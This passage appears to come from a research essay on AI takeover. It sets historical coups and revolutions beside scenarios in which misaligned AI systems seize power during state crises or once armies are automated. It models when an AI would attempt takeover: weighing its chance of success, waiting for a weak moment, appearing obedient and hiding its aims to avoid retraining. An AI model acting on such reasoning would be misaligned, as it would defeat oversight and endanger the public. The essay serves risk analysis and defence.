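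Kokotajlo chose these examples for their success, a weakness they share with the famous revolutions. When someone asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died out, and that some attempts on India had probably failed too. The Spanish forces were also small only at the start. The Spaniards fought with an army that was 98 percent native, as one side in a large war between native peoples, though they ended up ruling both sides.

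### How AI progress could bring on a crisis

Rapid AI progress could make war more likely, even if every AI system did what its users wanted. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is so destructive, two rational governments should usually be able to find a bargain they both prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway if they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain, or if they misjudge each other's strength.

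Fast progress could worsen both problems. A government that expects a rival to gain an unbeatable lead in military technology might attack while it still can, because nothing would force the rival to keep its promises later. Secret research would make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength. Leaders would also have to make decisions about weapons that nobody had used before, with little time to learn from mistakes.

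Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that civil wars, proxy wars and other regional conflicts are likely to raise the chance of a war between great powers as AI improves. During the Cold War, the superpowers kept their proxy wars from turning into a direct war, but they had hours to make decisions and could talk to each other. AI may shorten that time and spread falsehoods through the information that leaders rely on. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the data begin in 1946.

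Kempkey and colleagues also suggest that these wars could make it easier for AI systems to escape human control. A government that fears defeat may deploy AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. If it has lost many officers and officials in a long war, it may let AI systems take over intelligence, planning and some decisions. In the confusion of war, people may also struggle to notice that a system is misbehaving, or to work out whose it is.

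After foreign contractors left Afghanistan, its government struggled to keep its helicopters flying and to track its supplies. A government in that position might welcome AI systems that could do the contractors' work, but it would then depend on systems it could neither check nor replace.

Kempkey and colleagues consider this the most speculative of their claims. Armies may prefer weapons they know to be reliable, because a failure in war is so damaging. Making AI systems safe may also require little sacrifice of speed or capability, and ordinary competition between developers may rush deployment just as much as war does. The argument also depends on smaller states and armed groups getting hold of AI systems capable enough to be dangerous.

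### Petrograd as a precedent

The Bolsheviks' seizure of Petrograd also appears in arguments about AI as a direct precedent for takeover. In this account, a small, disciplined party displaced a larger but divided elite by quietly occupying telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings. Its propaganda presented the takeover as the inevitable will of the workers, and its rivals could not organise a response in time. An AI system with influence over communications and logistics would be in a similar position, and could also tailor its propaganda to each person.

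The Bolsheviks did occupy much of the city within about a day, usually without resistance, and their opponents were divided. But this account begins too late, because by the time the Bolsheviks took any buildings, almost the whole garrison had agreed to ignore orders that the Soviet's committee had not approved.

The Bolshevik party was also larger and less disciplined than the account implies. It had at least 200,000 members, and its local leaders often ignored Lenin. Its propaganda worked best on soldiers who already wanted to avoid the front. In July, the party had used much the same message and failed to win over four of the regiments that led the February mutiny. Holding the buildings also did not give the Bolsheviks control of the senior railway, postal and telegraph officials, who opposed them.

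*Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, offers a better defence of the precedent. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses the study in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when everyone in the army expects it to. Radio stations matter because a claim of victory that nobody contradicts can change those expectations. A minority can therefore win even if most soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know they are the majority.

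Singh's theory suggests that an army would be especially vulnerable if all its officers relied on the same AI system to tell them what was happening. The theory fits Petrograd less well, because soldiers there had formed their expectations over months of public meetings, elections and votes in their own units. The Bolsheviks had spent those months competing for the loyalty of armed men who could refuse to fight, whereas an automated army might have no soldiers able to refuse.

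### When nobody is left to refuse

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most computer code, make most financial trades and would fight any war. People no longer understand much of what these systems do, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring and enforce the law. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He expects AI systems to have this power even in futures that go well, where people have first made sure that the systems would not try to use it. In 2023 he thought that people would probably be fine if all the systems then trained with deep learning, the main method of modern AI, turned against them at once.

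The scenario in Christiano's 2019 post is an automation window, and it does not require a crisis. Military leaders might one day issue an order and find that their own forces ignore it. This happened to Kornilov in April 1917, when soldiers in Petrograd obeyed the Soviet rather than him. Kornilov could see that the soldiers were unhappy, but misaligned AI systems might look obedient until they ignore the order.

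Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument that automation could remove a check on power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems could fully replace soldiers and civil servants, that protection would disappear. This would matter even if an army automated only some of its units, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

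Kornilov's march on Petrograd in 1917 failed because railway workers and soldiers would not cooperate, which supports the claim that refusal can stop a seizure of power. But refusal also helped bring down governments, including Kerensky's and Batista's. An automated army would not refuse orders, so automation could make a state much harder for a human vanguard to seize. The state would instead be vulnerable to any person or AI system that gained control of its machines.

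Forethought expects crises to speed up automation. The threat of war could push armies to deploy AI systems without adequate safeguards, and a pandemic, disaster or political upheaval could lead a head of state to do the same under emergency powers. AI might itself cause some of the upheaval, for example through job losses or disputes over whether AI systems should have rights. A crisis window could therefore help open an automation window that outlasts the crisis.

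### From human coups to AI takeover

*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, especially heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. It warns about AI systems that obey only one leader, systems secretly loyal to someone, and powerful systems that only a few people can use. Some of this reasoning also applies to AI systems acting for themselves.

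The argument about losing human refusal applies almost unchanged when an AI system, rather than a general, tries to seize power. Soldiers who would refuse a general's illegal orders would presumably refuse an AI system's too, and replacing those soldiers removes the protection in both cases. The argument about hidden aims also applies, because a system that secretly serves an executive and one that secretly pursues its own goals could both appear obedient.

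A president can openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and might win that argument. But an AI system has no comparable legal claim to power, so it would have to deceive people or act through someone who has one.

That person could be the leader of a human coup. Forethought notes that someone might seize power with AI systems that only seem loyal, and rule until the systems took power themselves. In AXRP's interview, Davidson says that a president who gave such systems control of a robot army would be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover". Sihanouk made a similar mistake in 1970, when he lent his name and his following to the Khmer Rouge. By the time they won, he could not control them.

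Davidson expects people to be able to hide loyalties in AI systems before the systems can hide their own aims. Someone trying to hide a loyalty could have many AI systems work on the problem, whereas a misaligned system would have to work out alone, without practice, how to pass every test. If he is right, the risk of a human coup will arrive first. He still considers AI takeover the more important danger overall.

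*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile rather than Russia as its precedent. It uses the military coup of September 1973 to illustrate how an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful opponent, in a way that is hard to prevent or reverse, though it notes that people carried out the whole coup. Chile is a closer match for an automation window than Petrograd is, because the government fell to the forces that were supposed to defend it. Even so, the Chilean commanders needed thousands of soldiers to follow them.

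Automated forces might also change sides more suddenly than human ones. In the example based on Kuran's theory, ten people with different thresholds turned against their government one after another. Ten copies of the same AI system might all have the same threshold. If each would stop obeying only once half of the others had, none would go first, and all ten would look loyal. If a shock then lowered the shared threshold to zero, all ten would stop obeying at once. Observers would have even less warning than American officials had in Afghanistan, where districts surrendered one by one.

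Real armed forces would probably be less uniform. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that an automated military might use hundreds of different AI systems to run different equipment, and that it may be very hard for any one system to ensure it could control them all. Forethought wants governments to preserve that variety by using several independent AI developers for their military systems. It also wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups.

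Letting AI systems refuse illegal orders would partly make up for the loss of people whom automation replaces and who might have refused, but it would mean trusting the systems to judge which orders are legal. Forethought acknowledges that people may be reluctant to give them that role, especially in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree. A misaligned system that was allowed to refuse illegal orders could refuse a lawful order to shut down and claim that it was obeying the law.

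## Objections to the comparison with AI, and the replies

Some critics reject the comparison between AI systems and armed vanguards outright. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and compare it with electricity and the internet. On that view, people might use AI to seize a state, but AI systems would not seize one for themselves. Other critics accept that AI systems might pursue aims of their own, but deny that the history of vanguards is a good guide to what would happen next.

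### Soldiers who stood aside for people

One objection comes from the historical cases rather than from writing about AI. Small armed groups won largely because soldiers changed sides or stood aside, and the soldiers did this for other human beings. The Petrograd garrison followed a Soviet that soldiers had helped to elect. Afghan outposts surrendered on terms that village elders brought them. Castro's rebels made surrender safer by handing prisoners to the Red Cross. An AI system has no relatives among the soldiers and no record of sparing prisoners, so soldiers would have little reason to trust its promises.

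Soldiers might not know that they were helping an AI system. Many Cambodian peasants fought for Prince Sihanouk without knowing that Pol Pot was in charge. If an AI system worked through a general or a politician, soldiers would still be standing aside for a human. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups also points out that an automated army would have few soldiers to win over.

AI systems may also be able to win people over directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI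 systems moved it 4.6 points further. Debaters who then practised against the AI were still less persuasive than it was. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. An AI system limited to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed, did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

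The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This is only a little reassuring, because a garrison that stands aside for even three days may decide who governs.

Reaching people is probably harder than persuading them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation afterward. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Chatbots cannot force people into open arguments, so Velez and colleagues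 think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Suppose that 40 percent of a garrison's soldiers would refuse to defend the government, and that the government falls if 50 percent refuse. If a soldier's loyalty were as easy to change as an opinion about economic policy, an AI system would need open conversations with about half the garrison to add 10 percentage points. Eight weeks of quiet argument with every soldier would add only one percentage point. Hidden persuasion would therefore have little effect, and open persuasion would give the authorities time to notice. An AI system might still argue openly for something popular while hiding what it meant to do with the result, much as the Bolsheviks did when they campaigned for soviet power.

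Knowing that they are talking to an AI does not seem to make people much more guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to an AI, but some people believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more open to opposing views when they thought a message came from AI.

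The evidence is mixed on whether warning people makes AI less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found no detectable loss of persuasion when people knew the AI would try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that persuasion fell on all 60 British policy issues it tested when people saw the chatbot's intent and its exact instructions. The fuller disclosure may explain the difference, though the topics differed too. An AI system with hidden aims would be very unlikely to disclose this information itself.

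In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to the technology. Most experiments also give people no choice about whether to listen. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that such research ignores whether people consider AI outreach legitimate. Legitimacy mattered a great deal in Petrograd, where many soldiers would act for the Soviet but not for the Bolshevik Party.

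An AI system may not need to persuade anyone if people already rely on its judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysis specialists to study a policy with an AI agent's help. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. An officer who asks an AI system whether a position can be held might defer to it in the same way.

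None of these experiments asked people to break an oath or risk prison. Researchers could come closer to settling the matter with a war game in which serving officers had an AI adviser with a randomly chosen preference. They could measure how often the officers followed the adviser when their commanders urged them to do the opposite. If the officers stopped deferring to it under that pressure, the objection would be much stronger.

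### Machines that need a working country

Another objection drawn from the cases is that AI systems depend on infrastructure that guerrillas can do without. Guerrillas can live off a country that has largely stopped working, as the Taliban did when they taxed farmers in districts where the Afghan government could not keep a road open. AI systems need electricity, cooling, network connections and eventually new chips, and a collapse may destroy all of these. Their needs are more like those of the Afghan air force, which could not manage without foreign contractors, than those of the Taliban.

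Of these needs, power is more urgent than replacement chips. A data centre that loses its power supply stops when its backup fuel runs out, but its chips wear out slowly. If 10 percent of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 59 percent of the original chips would still work after five years and 35 percent after ten. With a secure power supply, an AI system could therefore outlast a crisis of several months, but it could not run a ruined country for decades unless someone rebuilt the industry that makes the chips.

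The states in the historical cases mostly collapsed because people stopped obeying orders, and the physical infrastructure often survived. Cuba produced more sugar in 1958 than in 1957, even as Batista's army was giving up. The Bolsheviks captured bridges and railway stations in working order. An AI system that took advantage of such a collapse might inherit power stations that still ran.

An AI system that seized power would need people to run the infrastructure it took over. The Bolsheviks faced hostile railway and telegraph officials and came to depend on the tsar's former officers. Engineers could similarly refuse to work for an AI system, or demand a share of power. They would have less bargaining power as robots took over repairs, so this objection is stronger for the near future than for the heavily automated world that Christiano describes.

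People also depend on AI systems, which could make them slow to switch the systems off. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure. If AI systems balanced the electricity grid, shutting them down might also cut power to hospitals. But people ran grids without AI until recently and could probably learn to do so again, whereas no AI system can run without electricity.

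Engineers could measure how long data centres, power stations and chip factories keep working without staff, and which repairs machines can do alone. As long as these facilities can run unattended for only days or weeks, an AI system that caused a physical collapse would probably destroy itself. If they could eventually run for years, the objection would lose most of its force.

### The countries that remain

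A vanguard has to defeat one government, but an AI system that seized one country would still face all the others. Foreign armies helped to end several revolutionary governments, including those of Finland and Afghanistan. A state run by AI systems would probably alarm its neighbours at least as much as Béla Kun's Hungary did.

The cases suggest this objection, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein discusses a version of it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Goldstein thinks that AI systems could fight a civil war in a country with weak political institutions, win it and form their own state. That state could later go to war with human ones, so one country's collapse could lead to a larger conflict. Goldstein suggests that governments commit in advance to intervening against any such revolt.

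Promises of foreign help have a poor record. France sent help to Mobutu in 1977 and 1978 but not in 1997, and Assad's foreign backers were too busy to save him in 2024. Governments might treat an AI revolt as a threat to all of them and act more reliably. But they would need to recognise it in time, which would be hard if the AI systems were governing through a human president.

AI systems might also turn against people in several countries at once. Revolutionary ideas crossed borders in 1917–1919 too, but AI systems in different countries could be copies of the same model, which the soldiers in Petrograd and Berlin were not. Suppose that a takeover requires the AI systems in three countries to be willing to take part, and that each has a 30 percent chance of being willing. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are willing is 2.7 percent (0.3³). If all three countries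 use copies of the same model, it could be close to 30 percent. Carlsmith notes that copies of a model are likely to share its flaws, and that different companies' models may share some flaws too if the companies train them in similar ways.

Carlsmith also points out that the systems need not plan anything together. If one company's AI system rebelled and people asked another company's system to help stop it, the second might rebel for its own reasons.

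Researchers could test how correlated these failures are by giving models from different developers the same difficult situations. If two models each misbehaved in 10 percent of the situations and their failures were independent, both would misbehave in about 1 percent. If both misbehaved in closer to 10 percent, one country's AI systems would offer little protection against another's.

### Institutions that can recover

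Openings to seize power have causes, and governments can try to remove them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. This objection comes from writing about AI, unlike those drawn from the cases, but it concerns AI risks in general rather than takeover during a state's collapse.

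Resilience can make a large difference in the earlier example of a society that depends on automation. Its ability to recover fell by 5 points a year and became too low after 12 years, or after 8 if there was a war. If regular practice at working without AI reduced the annual loss to 2 points, that would take 30 years, or 20 with a war. The society would still eventually lose its ability to recover unless practice stopped the decline.

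The autumn of 2026 provided some evidence for both sides. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That supports Kapoor and colleagues, because organisations already know most of what they need to do.

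The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) covers outages between 11 and 17 November that affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. In the same week, a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to fix software flaws that AI had found.

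The American state survived that week without any sign of soldiers or officials refusing orders, so it had a good deal of room for error. But this was a weak test, because nobody was trying to use the failures to take power. Pendleton and colleagues warn that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Work on those protections is also at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint to Confront AI Cyber Disruption* (2026) announced preliminary work toward guidance on protecting infrastructure from AI-powered attacks.

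Defences against criminals may also fail against an organisation's own AI systems. A backup helps only if it does not share the fault that stopped the main system, so a port has no real backup if the same model runs both the port and the plan for reopening it.

Another reason Kapoor and colleagues doubt a sudden takeover is that they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, frontier AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Taking over a country is also open-ended, with few chances to practise. But Kapoor and colleagues do not treat this limit as permanent, because they expect capabilities to keep improving and plan to repeat the tests.

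Drills would give better evidence of resilience than an accidental outage. A bank, hospital or electricity company could switch off its AI systems once a year and record how long its staff took to restore essential services. If recovery took longer each year, the organisation would be losing its ability to recover, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

An AI system that had a chance to seize power might still choose not to. Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI system would seek power against its developers' wishes. It must be able to make and carry out plans, including plans for gaining power. It must care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. Seeking power must also look better to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet roughly the first two conditions,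 because such systems are useful, but considers the last much less certain.

Whether seeking power looks better depends on the chance of success and on four things the AI system may care about:

- satisfaction, or how much it values the best option that does not involve seizing power;
- ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying;
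- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

In a simple version, a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI system, a failed attempt is worth 0, and continued cooperation is worth *b*. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p* on average. The system should therefore try only if *p* is greater than *b*. Suppose that a window raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.30:

| Value of cooperation (*b*) | Before the window (*p* = 0.05) | During the window (*p* = 0.30) |
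|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 0.1 | Cooperates | Attempts takeover |
| 0.02 | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover |

The window changes a system's behaviour only if its *b* is between 0.05 and 0.30. A system whose *b* is 0.02 would already have tried, and people would probably have caught it. The other two systems behave identically in ordinary times, so people cannot use a long record of good behaviour to tell which one they have.

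Failure aversion makes an attempt less attractive. If failure is worth −*f* instead of 0, the system should try only if *p* exceeds (*b* + *f*)/(1 + *f*). If *b* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.5, the chance of success has to exceed 0.4, so the system declines even during the window. Inhibition can have the same effect. If the lying and violence involved reduced the value of success from 1 to 0.3, an attempt with a 30 percent chance of success would be worth 0.09, just less than the 0.1 from cooperating.

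Developers can therefore reduce the risk without making an AI system perfectly trustworthy or completely powerless. Carlsmith distinguishes between motivation control, which shapes what a system wants, and option control, which shapes what it can do. Resilient institutions are a form of option control because they keep *p* low during a crisis. Uganda's government combined similar methods against rebels. Its soldiers and informers made rebellion less likely to succeed, while amnesties and promised jobs made giving up more attractive.

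Many classic arguments about AI takeover assume a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system could ignore the risk of failure and would not need to wait for a state to weaken. The comparison with vanguards is more relevant to AI systems that might succeed but would probably fail. The argument that power is useful for almost any aim is not enough to establish whether those systems would try to seize it.

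Researchers could estimate a system's willingness to take such risks by varying its apparent chance of getting away with misbehaviour. Good behaviour at every level of that chance would be evidence of a high *b* or strong inhibitions. The main difficulty is that a capable system may recognise the test and behave well because it expects to be caught.

### Waiting for a better moment

An AI system might succeed more often than human rebels did on average by waiting until a state was unusually weak. But human rebels chose when to act too. Lenin opposed an uprising in July 1917 and demanded one in September, and the leaders of the sixteen failed groups that Lewis found in Uganda decided when to fight. Their success rates therefore already include the effects of ordinary patience. To do better, an AI system would have to wait longer than human rebels could, or judge the moment more accurately.

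Waiting for a chance to seize power should be easier for software in some ways. It does not grow old, and if it does nothing suspicious while it waits, an informer may have no plot to report. But developers often replace and retrain AI systems, and retraining could change a system's aims before that chance comes.

Suppose that a window opens in one year out of ten, that the chance of success is 30 percent in those years and 5 percent in the other, quiet years, and that a patient system acts only during a window. If it has a 95 percent chance of surviving each quiet year with its aims unchanged, it has about a 69 percent chance of reaching a window and about a 21 percent chance of success overall. That is about four times its chance if it acted at once in a quiet year. If its chance of surviving each quiet year with its aims unchanged is only 50 percent, its overall chance of success is about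 5.5 percent, barely more than the 5 percent it would have by acting at once.

Frequent replacement therefore offers some protection, but it has two weaknesses. A system gains little by waiting if it expects to lose its aims soon, so one that values cooperation very little may try to seize power early. Replacement also helps little if the next system has the same aims. Carlsmith thinks some flaws may carry over between generations of AI systems. In that case, an early generation could leave the attempt to a later one.

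The example also assumes that the system always recognises a window. Few people foresaw how quickly Kabul or Damascus would fall, and AI systems may also find such collapses hard to predict. If the system judges each year correctly 80 percent of the time, fewer than a third of the years that look like windows will be real. The chance of success in an apparent window falls from 0.30 to about 0.13. A system with a *b* of 0.1 would still try, but one with a *b* of 0.2 would now decline.

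Forecasting contests could help to show how much of an advantage AI systems have in timing. Researchers could ask AI systems and human experts to predict coups and collapses months ahead, then compare their accuracy over several years. If the AI systems did no better than the experts, there would be little reason to expect their timing to make them more successful than human rebels.

### Why a bargain might fail

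If AI systems and people wanted different things, they might still prefer a deal to a fight. Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of war to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. In the model, the two sides divide resources worth 1 in total. A war destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. A side with a chance *p* of winning can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and should fight only if that is more than it would get in peace.

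Suppose that AI systems have a 30 percent chance of winning a war against people and that the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. The AI systems can expect to get 24 percent of the original resources from war (0.3 × 0.8), and people can expect 56 percent. Any agreement that gives the AI systems between 24 and 44 percent, and people the rest, would leave both sides better off than fighting. Goldstein gives several reasons why they might not reach such an agreement.

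People and AI systems may disagree about who would win. If the AI systems put their chances at 60 percent and people put them at 10 percent, the AI systems will demand at least 0.48 and people will offer no more than 0.28. Their estimates could easily differ this much, because test scores are a poor guide to how an AI system would do in a war and nobody has ever fought a war against AI. People may also refuse to believe that AI systems can bargain at all.

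Even if people and AI systems agree about the odds of winning a conflict, people might attack early because they could not trust increasingly powerful AI systems to keep a deal. Some proposed compromises would also change the balance of power. For example, AI systems that accepted an off-switch would give up much of their ability to enforce the rest of the agreement.

A crisis window could create the opposite problem. While the state is weak, the AI systems in the example can expect 0.24 from fighting. Once the state recovers and their chance of winning falls to 5 percent, they can expect only 0.04. People might promise them a share of 0.30 during the crisis, but would have much less reason to keep the promise afterwards. AI systems that foresaw this might fight while the state was still weak. This extends Goldstein's argument, which mostly concerns AI systems whose power keeps growing.

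A war involving AI systems might also be harder to limit once it had begun. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. But AI systems may have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities.

To make war less likely, Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property rights or a role in democratic politics. In Carlsmith's terms, such rights would raise *b*, the value of cooperation. But property could also help an AI system gain power. If it raised *b* from 0.10 to 0.35 and the chance of success during a window from 0.30 to 0.40, a system willing to attempt a takeover before would still be willing. Whether such rights reduce the danger depends on whether they raise the value of cooperation more than the chance of success.

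Bargaining also requires each side to admit what it wants, and an AI system that admitted to hostile aims might expect its developers to retrain it. Developers could try something like Uganda's amnesty for former rebels by making small, verifiable promises to AI systems and keeping them. Researchers could test this on models they had trained to have a hidden aim, by checking whether the models became more willing to reveal it. If they did not, Goldstein's pessimism about bargains would look more justified.
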